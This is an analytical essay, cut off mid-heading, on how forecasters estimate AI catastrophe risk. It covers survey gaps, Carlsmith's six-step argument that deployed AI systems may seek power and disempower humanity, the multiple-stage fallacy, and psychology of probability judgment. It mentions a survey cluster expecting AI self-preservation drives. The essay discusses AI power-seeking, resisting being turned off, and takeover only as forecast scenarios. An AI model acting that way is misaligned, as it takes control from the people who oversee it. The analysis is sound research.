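In the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Because this was a single question, there are no separate estimates to add up. The median answer was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming that such an event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031.

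This implies a probability by 2031 of about 16% (62% × 25%) for the experts and 17.5% for the superforecasters. Multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate, but it can substitute for a direct forecast.

Any event that kills a million people also kills 50, and the two studies use the same threshold for financial damage, so the 16% should be at least as high as the Delphi study's probability for any catastrophe of that kind. Instead, it is slightly below the confidence interval for dangerous capabilities alone, which the Delphi study puts at 21.5%. Even the strongest dependence between the 24 risks would only lower their combined probability to 21.5%, so dependence alone can't reconcile the two studies.

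Part of the gap may come from comparing a mean with a median. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the general extinction question was about three times the median. If the answers about dangerous capabilities are even half as skewed, their median is below 16%.

The 21.5% estimate also assumes no new safeguards, whereas the panel's forecasters were free to expect some. With new safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities drops to 12%, so someone who gave new safeguards a 63% chance would put the overall probability at about 15.5%.

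Either difference could bring the largest single risk down to the panel's figure. But the other 23 risks would then have to add almost nothing to it, which would require the risks to overlap almost completely. For anyone who expects less overlap, the gap between 16% and a total of 50% or more would remain.

The Delphi experts may simply be more worried. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than other experts, especially about their own specialties. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) draws on a wider range of professions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier report, lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The two panels plausibly differ in outlook, but the superforecasters' answers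 are a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation. The superforecasters have no special stake in AI risk, yet they considered the smaller disaster more likely than LEAP's experts did.

Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". For a probability of 21.5%, that range includes anything above about 2%, so the comparison doesn't help decide between 16% and 21.5%, or between either figure and a much lower one.

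Intangible harms account for some of the difference. Someone who expects AI to help a few companies or governments seize power without bloodshed could give power centralization a high probability of catastrophe and still doubt that AI will cause a disaster measured in deaths or dollars. But intangible harms probably don't account for the part of the difference that comes from the two largest Delphi risks, which are more physical. A catastrophic attack with an AI-designed weapon, or one that cut off power to several countries, would almost certainly kill 50 people. The panel's forecasters also had such disasters in mind, since they most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

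The word "event" may matter more. It appears in the panel's question, but the Delphi question is only about how much harm a risk will cause over five years, and small losses can add up to $100 billion in that time without any single disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) blurred this distinction by saying that the study defined a catastrophic outcome as "an event" with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible effects.

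Some of the experts were clearly thinking of accumulated losses rather than an event. One converted the $100 billion into $20 billion a year and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if AI was going well for society as a whole.

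Most raters can't have reasoned like the first of these experts, or the mean for weapons and cyberattacks would be close to 100%. But a few who did would be enough to account for the gap. If one rater in ten gave a 90% probability of catastrophe because of running losses, those raters would contribute 9 of the mean's 21 percentage points, and the mean among everyone else would be about 13%, below the panel's 16%.

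## Multiplying the steps of an argument for catastrophe

The Delphi experts rated risks that could each cause catastrophe on its own. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) instead sets out an argument in which catastrophe occurs only if six things all happen by 2070. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using an accurate picture of what gaining power over people would bring about.

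| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
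| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. That change is well within the uncertainty he had described. Low and high guesses for the steps gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

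The product covers only catastrophes that pass through all six steps, so Carlsmith calls it a lower bound. It leaves out, for example, a catastrophe in which someone accidentally deploys a power-seeking system that didn't look attractive to deploy. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Where dependence enters the product

The multiplication doesn't assume that the steps are independent. However three events are connected,

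P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

and the same pattern continues for longer chains. Any dependence belongs inside the conditional probabilities, so the product is right only if each number assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose that six steps each have a 60% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.6^6, or about 5%. If they are linked so that each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.6 × 0.9^5, or about 35%. Each step can still have a 60% chance overall, provided that it has only a 15% chance when the step before it fails (60% × 90% + 40% × 15% = 60%). A respondent who believes the steps are linked this way but considers each one alone will answer 60% six times. Each answer is accurate for its step, but multiplying them gives less than a seventh of the probability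 this person should assign to all six happening.

In Carlsmith's argument the mistake can be worse, because some later steps can't happen unless earlier ones do. For example, AI can't disempower humanity by 2070 unless somebody has built it. Someone who agreed with all of Carlsmith's numbers would put the overall chance of disempowerment by this route at 5.4%. If they entered that figure for the fifth step instead of 40%, the product would fall from 5.1% to 0.7%, because their doubts about the first four steps would count twice.

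Ignoring dependence between steps can also make the product of a respondent's probabilities too high. The philosopher David Wallace, one of the report's reviewers, suspects that understanding how to build such systems is closely connected to understanding their goals. If so, success at the first step makes the third less likely.

An appendix to the report shows that Carlsmith did let one step affect another. There he shortens the argument to three steps, partly by dropping the one about incentives, and lowers the probability of the third step from 40% to 35%. He explains that without strong incentives, power-seeking systems are less likely to look attractive to deploy. Since he gives strong incentives an 80% chance, his answers imply a probability x for the third step without them:

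80% × 40% + 20% × x = 35%, so x = 15%

On these figures, strong incentives raise the chance of the third step from 15% to 40%, a substantial positive dependence. The 15% is rough, because it would be 25% if Carlsmith had written 37% instead of 35%.

### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve reviewers estimated the overall probability of catastrophe by 2070. Half gave 2% or less, and the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%. At the high end, Soares gave 77% or more in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe.

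Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, put the same questions to 21 superforecasters in September 2022. They first worked alone. Afterwards they challenged one another's answers on a shared platform, where more superforecasters joined them, and they updated their forecasts in May 2023. The final medians were:

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
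| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The decomposition makes the disagreement easier to find. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters, so they nearly agree about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Given such a disaster, Carlsmith's last two steps imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters' imply 2%. Part of this gap comes from the sixth step, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of ethics because it concerns how bad a future under AI control would be. If the superforecasters had used his 95% for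 that step, their product for all six steps would be 0.5%.

All of these answers are more than three years old, and many respondents would probably give the first step a higher probability today. If that step were certain and the others stayed the same, Carlsmith's product would be 7.9%. But the others might change too. Soares would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070, so for him the probabilities of the later steps depend on when the first one happens, which a yes-or-no question about 2070 doesn't capture.

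The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their medians. They may have failed to link the steps when they answered them one by one, but using medians can produce such a gap by itself. In the first round, before the forecasters saw one another's answers, the product of the medians was higher than the median overall estimate, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%.

The first-round answers are public for each person, so we can avoid the problem by multiplying each forecaster's own six numbers. These are some of the results:

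| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 8 | 0.0000018% | 0.000002% |
| AI expert 3 | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |

For 13 of the 21 forecasters, the overall estimate matches the product, or nearly does, after allowing for rounding. Four gave a higher overall estimate and one gave a lower one. Three others left out an answer or gave an overall estimate too vague to compare. One of the four with higher estimates gave two sets of answers, which are averaged in the published data, so that comparison is unreliable.

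The 13 matches are not evidence that these people linked the steps correctly, because they most likely multiplied their answers to get the overall estimate instead of judging it separately. A figure like 0.000002% is unlikely to come from intuition. Most of the earlier reviewers probably multiplied too, since nine of the ten whose numbers allow the comparison gave an overall figure close to their product. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI timelines and gave 65% overall, against a product of 44%.

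AI expert 4 may have mistakenly answered the later steps without assuming that the earlier ones had happened. This forecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three steps and 5% for catastrophe overall. All four numbers make sense together if 7% is the overall chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from AI by 2070, rather than the chance given the first three steps. Read as conditional probabilities, the answers for the steps imply a risk 700 times smaller than the reported 5%. The forecaster's written reasons aren't public, so this explanation is a guess.

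AI expert 9's answers are harder to reconcile. This forecaster gave the last step a 10% chance and catastrophe overall a 15% chance, but a chain of steps can't be more likely than any one of them. The answers could be consistent only if the overall estimate included catastrophes that bypass some of the steps.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 and estimate the chance that humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of that technology. The median answer was 6%. They also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, so the two answers together suggest a risk of about 2.4%, more than ten times the product of 0.2%. However, the direct question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen. It also concerns a different kind of AI, since the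 same forecasters gave the systems in Carlsmith's first step an 80% chance of existing by 2070. The gap therefore can't show how much they understated the links between the steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people should avoid estimates of this kind altogether. He calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" when someone divides an event into stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a number that is far too small. He says this happens because people don't fully assume that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate the later ones, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones.

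His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the later stages using his original view of Trump rather than the one he would hold after watching Trump win for months. Even someone who knows the rule may not revise their view enough, because imagining a victory is less persuasive than seeing one.

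One forecast is weak evidence of a general fault, especially when the outcome was already known to be surprising. Yudkowsky had also called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an egregious case of this fault. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes on purpose because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

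The preference for middling probabilities is the easiest of the three problems to quantify. If a person gives about 50% to every step, the answer depends only on the number of steps, and is about 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that readers who have studied overconfidence are especially vulnerable, because they distrust answers such as 90% even when those answers are right. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of "linear" models of AI risk. He argues that someone with no evidence either way should give doom a higher probability than such a model first suggests, because of how the model's layers are related.

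Soares suspects that this habit produced most of Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between 1.6% and 12.5%. As a check, Soares quickly answered both versions of the argument and got 77% from the three-step version and 69% from the six-step version, although both were supposed to describe nearly the same event. Soares took the difference as a sign that he had committed the fallacy too.

Carlsmith's own three-step version gives about 5%, the same as his six-step version. If a preference for middling answers had determined the result, halving the number of steps should have raised it. But Carlsmith made the two versions consistent on purpose and was used to thinking in six steps, so he doubts that the exercise removes much bias. A better test would use people who had each seen only one version.

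Nearly half of the superforecasters' answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, so they don't look especially middling. On the fourth and fifth steps, though, only one of their 42 answers was 90% or more, while Kokotajlo gave 90% and 95%. The percentages alone don't show whether the superforecasters underestimated how much the earlier steps should change their minds, or took those steps fully into account and still believed that people would stop a dangerous system in time.

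Soares argues that these two steps are linked because an AI system capable of causing a trillion dollars of damage might be only slightly less capable than one that could kill everyone, and developers could pass quickly from one level to the other. He therefore doubts there will be many disasters large enough to serve as a warning but small enough to survive. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising the fifth step to reflect a stronger link. Raising that step's probability from 40% to 80%, without changing the others, would double the product of his probabilities to about 10%.

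Carlsmith rejects the broader idea that dividing an argument into steps is a mistake. Some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. It takes skill to choose steps that make the connections clear. If one factor affects several steps, he suggests making it a step of its own. In the Trump example, a forecaster could first ask whether Trump is an unusually effective campaigner, and then estimate his chances in each case.

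For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for a shared driver include a very fast increase in AI abilities, a general failure of governments and other institutions to respond competently, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. The last of these would make the steps dependent in a forecaster's mind even with no causal link between them. The difficulty of making AI safe may have nothing to do with the speed of its arrival, but if one of Yudkowsky's surprising predictions came true, a forecaster would have reason to take the others more seriously.

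### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

Carlsmith also rewrote his argument in positive terms, giving humanity a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe because at least one of the six steps would fail. Soares objects that this is the same calculation, since catastrophe still requires all six steps to hold. Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Soares gives an example in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes safety seriously. With chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% risk of catastrophe.

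Soares doesn't endorse those numbers, but they show how much the result can depend on which steps are multiplied. If all of Carlsmith's steps happen, catastrophe follows, so the risk is at least the product of their probabilities. But Soares's product caps the chance of survival only if humanity needs all three of his conditions. Carlsmith replies that it surely doesn't, because people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years, or solve it despite a poor research culture. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its overall chance could be as high as 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%.

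The multiple-stage fallacy can affect this chain too. More time to prepare would probably improve the research culture, so someone who multiplied the probabilities of the two conditions as if they were independent would underestimate the chance of survival.

Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, put the overall risk at 30%. He objected that Carlsmith's steps lead readers to think about how to avoid one bad event. He would prefer them to ask what would make a good outcome nearly certain, as players of a strategy board game ask which positions would make a win nearly certain. In a secure future, no developer anywhere could release a system that takes over. That is harder to achieve than making one system safe, so he thinks readers who picture a single system will give the later steps probabilities that are too low.

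His concern about the number of developers applies to Carlsmith's fourth step, which comes true if any deployed system causes enough damage. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing such a system. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. If they all use the same safety method and it works for all or none of them, the chance is 5%. Dependence between developers within a step therefore lowers the risk, whereas dependence between steps in Carlsmith's chain raises it. A respondent who gives one number for the fourth step has to assume, knowingly or not, how dependent the developers' failures are.

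Carlsmith agreed that a future in which nobody deploys such systems is important and that his report could have emphasized it more. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good outcome would require forecasting too many other things, including human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that some of these were outside the report's scope but still wanted to know which conditions would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

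### Mixing the answers of different people

In 2022 Froolow, a health economist, used a similar chain of six steps to argue that AI risk is probably lower than most people who study it believe. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online communities that often discuss AI risk, then generated 5,000 artificial sets of answers by taking the answer for each step from a respondent separately chosen at random. The product of the six answers was below 3% in about half of the sets, and Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%.

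This procedure separates answers that one person gave together. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 90%. The optimist's product is 0.0001% and the pessimist's is 53%, so the average of the two is about 27%. If we choose between their answers at random for each step, there are 64 possible chains, and 62 of them combine the two people's views. The average product across all the chains is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%.

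Someone who doesn't know which of the two to trust should also arrive at 27%. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, that is evidence for the pessimist, who expected it, so the chance of the second step rises to 82%. If both happen, the chance of the third is 89%, and the chance of each later step stays close to 90%. Neither the optimist nor the pessimist would revise their estimates. The increase comes entirely from uncertainty about which of them is right, and random mixing removes that increase.

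Readers of the essay raised this objection, and Froolow called it the strongest argument against the method. In reply, Froolow compared the mixed chains with the products of each respondent's own answers:

| | Simple average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own chain | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Chains mixed from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing nearly halved the simple average, though missing answers may account for a little of the difference. But the choice of average had a larger effect than the mixing did. The geometric mean of the odds (an event's probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen) gives very low answers much more influence than a simple average does.

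The geometric mean has a reasonable record for combining forecasts from different people, but it doesn't give the probability of catastrophe for someone unsure which of several risk levels is correct. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. Froolow's point that the average can hide many low estimates is still useful, but even the mixed answers give a risk of nearly 10% on the simple average.

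### Correlated opinions and dependent events

Froolow's method discards a correlation between people's answers, but it may still preserve the dependence that any one person sees between events, because each answer was supposed to assume that the earlier steps had occurred. If a respondent gives a late step 90% because the earlier steps would raise their estimate, that 90% still goes into the mixture.

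A survey of beliefs about AI safety shows how strongly opinions can cluster, but not how any respondent connects the events. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Those who thought people overstate catastrophic risks also tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and that people could always turn them off. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". A second group of beliefs, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combined the expectation that advanced systems would develop a drive for self-preservation with the view that catastrophe is worth worrying about.

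Some of these correlations may come from the respondents' backgrounds. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and only about a tenth of those invited took part. If safety researchers read the same papers and mostly accept their conclusions, they will agree with one another on several questions. This would produce a correlation even if none of them thought the answer to one question had any bearing on another.

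Conversely, a survey can find no correlation between two risks that every expert considers strongly dependent. For example, every expert might give a 50% chance that AI systems with their own goals will appear, and believe that an off switch would fail only if they do. The survey would find no correlation because the experts would all give the same answers.

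## Explanations of the gaps that do not involve dependence

Psychologists have known for decades that the probability people give for an event often doesn't match the probabilities they give for its parts. In many of their experiments, only one of the parts can happen, so the mismatch can't come from a belief that the parts occur together. The habits that cause these mismatches probably affect answers about AI too.

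### Naming the parts of an event

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, told 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old farmer with a heart attack. Each physician judged the chance of one outcome, which the researchers picked at random from four. The average answers were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in the hospital | 14% |
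| Leaves the hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

Exactly one of these will happen, so the sum should be 100%.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can see for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the judged probability of A, as against B, as A's share of the support:

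P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A detailed description usually has more support than a vague one of the same event, because details remind people of possibilities or make them more vivid. Suppose the farmer's four outcomes each have a support of 1. A physician who judges the first outcome weighs it against "anything else", which should have a support of 3. If the vague wording gives it only half that support, the answer is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, instead of 25%. If four physicians each judge a different outcome this way, their answers add up to 160%.

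The excess disappears when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the farmer would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the chance that he would die during it. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So people underrate the possibilities that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply overrating whatever they are asked about.

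The physicians were experts, but they were judging a familiar kind of patient. Koehler and colleagues used 115 Stanford students and staff, who guessed a student's main subject from one course the student had taken. Only seven gave probabilities for the four possible subjects that added up to 100% or less. No AI researcher has seen an AI catastrophe, so it would be surprising if AI researchers didn't show the same effect, but its size could be quite different.

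### Telling this effect apart from dependence

A sum above 100% proves that the physicians made a mistake, but AI catastrophes can happen together, so a sum of parts that exceeds the total could reflect either a mistake or overlap between the risks.

In the earlier example of five AI risks at 10% each, a forecaster who believes in the shared driver gives a total of 19%. A second forecaster considers the risks independent and, on reflection, would give each just over 4%, which also makes a total of 19%. But seeing each risk named and described raises this forecaster's separate answers to 10%.

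| Question | Shared driver | Independent, but raised by naming |
|---|---|---|
| Each risk on its own | 10% | 10% |
| At least one catastrophe, with no causes listed | 19% | 19% |
| At least one catastrophe, with the causes listed | 19% | More than 19% |
| A second catastrophe, if one has happened | 50% | About 10% |

The first two questions are the ones that surveys usually ask, and the two forecasters answer them identically. The other two separate them.

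For the third question, the list has to divide up causes that the total already covers. A researcher could replace "misuse of AI" with "misuse by terrorists, by a government or by anyone else". The first forecaster's total should stay at 19%, because nothing has been added. The second forecaster's total should rise, and a longer list should raise it further. Adding a cause that the original question excluded would spoil the test, because even a coherent forecaster's total could then rise. A list of far-fetched causes would also spoil it, because such a list can make the whole category seem less likely.

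A rise isn't necessarily an error, because a list can remind people of a danger they had overlooked. In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and put "none of the above" at 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. Some doctors in the first group may not have thought of appendicitis. Forgetfulness can't explain the farmer's case, since nobody forgets that a patient might live for five years. If a longer list makes AI researchers raise their totals, the higher totals may be more accurate, but the original gap would still not have come from dependence.

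Tversky and Koehler also found that the excess is smaller when people judge how often something happens instead of how probable it is. Researchers could therefore ask forecasters in how many of 1,000 possible futures each catastrophe occurs. The forecaster who believes in a shared driver should give equivalent answers in this format, while the sum of the other forecaster's parts should move closer to the total.

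Koehler and colleagues found that the sums rose when the evidence suited every option. For example, a statistics course, which fits all four of the social sciences in their experiment, led to higher sums than a course in modern physics, which fits none of them well. News of rapid AI progress similarly makes almost every AI risk look more plausible. A further test is therefore to have both forecasters assume that the driver is present. The first forecaster's parts and total should then fit independence. If the second forecaster's separate answers are still inflated, they will still be too high for the total.

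Of the survey results, the high Delphi estimates fit this effect best. Saeri and colleagues named and described 24 risks one at a time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about a smaller disaster named none, and the answers were lower than the estimates for the largest Delphi risks. The superforecasters' answers in the tournament do not show the effect, since their total was higher than the sum of their estimates for the named causes, though unlisted causes and the use of medians may have hidden it.

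### Even splits between the options

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suspect that people dividing probability among several options start by giving each an equal share and then adjust too little. Their answers therefore depend on how many options the researcher lists, a bias psychologists call partition dependence. In Fox and Clemen's studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

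Wording alone can suggest how many options there are. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a candidate's chance of getting a job. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities, getting the job or not, and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the candidates. Only 73 people took part, but *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated this and several related experiments with 603 Americans online. It found a weaker effect of wording for the job candidate and no consistent effect on choices between bets.

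The Delphi experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so an even split would give catastrophe 20%. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model an expert's answer as a weighted average of the expert's own view, an even split and the answers to earlier questions. Leaving out the earlier questions, and writing k for the weight on the even split, this becomes:

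answer = (1 − k) × own view + k × 20%

With k at 25%, an expert who thinks a catastrophe is 2% likely would answer 6.5%. If k was the same for every risk, it can't have been much higher than 25%, because even a risk that no expert thought could cause a catastrophe would get an average answer of k × 20%, and the lowest averages in the study were around 5%.

Correcting for a 25% weight on an even split would lower an average of 10% to 6.7%, and one of 5% to zero. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would hardly change because it is already close to 20%. If all 24 risks are independent, the total would fall from 93% to about 84%. An even split could therefore explain much of the probability given to the milder risks, but not the high totals.

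Researchers could test for partition dependence by splitting the lowest level of harm into two. With six levels instead of five, an even share for catastrophe would be 17% instead of 20%, so partition dependence predicts slightly lower answers for catastrophe. Experts' beliefs about how the risks are linked would give them no reason to change those answers.

Partition dependence might also explain why AI researchers in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment in the general question but only 9% to an "extremely bad" outcome. The first question has two possible results, which would pull answers towards 50%, while the second has five, which would pull them towards 20%. With the same formula, a weight of 24% and an underlying view of 5.5% would produce both means exactly. However, the 2022 means would require a weight of only 6%, and this habit shouldn't become four times as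 strong in a year. The 24% weight also can't apply to every researcher, because then every answer to the general question would be at least 12%, and the median was 5%.

An older experiment suggests a similar explanation for the gap between forecasts in years and forecasts in probabilities. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing. For each quantity, people gave a value that they thought it had a 10% or 90% chance of falling below. A second group saw the typical answers and gave the odds that each was too high or too low. The odds should have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1, apparently because people started from even odds and didn't adjust far enough.

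Starting from even odds doesn't explain the gap for AI. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, their median answer was 20. Researchers who were instead asked for the probability at 20 years had no reason to move if they started from even odds, but their median answer was 30%.

### Overrating "all of these" and underrating "any of these"

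Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. They overrated the chance that everything in a series would happen and underrated the chance that at least one thing would. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment of this kind with three bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
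| One red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| At least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second, and the second to the third, so they chose the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from a number they already have, here the 90% or 10% chance for a single draw, and adjust it too little.

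Both errors look like positive dependence. Someone who believes that five 10% risks are independent may, when asked for the chance that at least one occurs, start from 10% and stop at 19% instead of going on to 41%. The shared driver would produce the same 19%. Similarly, someone who guesses a 20% chance that six independent 60% steps all happen, when the product is 5%, seems to believe that the steps are linked. In the experiment, each marble went back into the bag before the next draw, so the draws were plainly independent.

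A researcher could therefore use marbles as a control, by asking forecasters to estimate, without calculating, the chance of getting at least one red marble when they draw one from each of five bags that are 10% red. If they say 19% for the marbles as well as for five AI risks, the same error could explain both answers. If they say about 41% for the marbles and 19% for AI, they are probably assuming that the AI risks are linked. This would require forecasters who haven't practiced such problems, since most superforecasters would recognize the calculation.

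Anchoring could explain why the superforecasters' overall estimate for Carlsmith's argument was higher than the product of their estimates for its steps, since it would lead them to overestimate the probability of the whole chain. Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy could also explain the gap, since it would lead them to underestimate the probabilities of the steps. But most of these forecasters seem to have multiplied their step estimates to get the overall one, so neither error is likely to explain many individual answers.

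Different starting points may help explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for every task and for every occupation. A researcher asked about "every task" might start from a typical task and adjust too little. Researchers asked about occupations had just named a job they expected to be among the last automated, so they may have started from that job. The second starting point is better, because machines can't do everything until they can do the hardest thing.

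A good story can make a chain of events seem more likely than its last link. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. They gave 0.47%, although the second event includes the first. (Both averages are geometric means.)

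People are more likely to rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone when they see a link between the events. When students compared "Mr. F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% chose the second as more probable. The figure dropped to 29% when the second statement was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate for both together. Seeing a real link between two events can therefore lead people to give an answer that no amount of dependence allows. The size of the error is then a poor measure of how strong they think the link is. The error can also occur without a link, since Beyth-Marom's *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* found that people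 overestimated combinations of events with and without causal connections.

The AI Impacts question about loss of control may have raised answers in the same way, by naming a cause that is easy to picture. But its mean answer was only about a fifth higher than the general question's, whereas adding the invasion of Poland more than tripled the forecasters' answer.

The researchers may also have averaged the risks instead of combining them. Carlson and Yates found, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two, as if they were averaging the parts. "Future AI advances" covers both frightening and far-fetched routes to extinction, so a researcher who averaged over them would give a lower answer than for the most frightening one. Or the researchers may have read the general question too narrowly. In one of Tversky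 and Kahneman's early studies, people thought a description fitted a physical education teacher better than a teacher, perhaps because "teacher" made them think of classrooms. Someone might likewise take "AI advances causing human extinction" to mean harm done by the technology itself, and leave out people's failure to control it.

Giving the same people both questions, with a note that the general one includes loss of control, would help distinguish a misreading from an error of judgment. If they had misread the general question, the reversal should disappear. An error of judgment can persist even when people answer both questions together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher for 65% of the students.

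### Answers without a settled view

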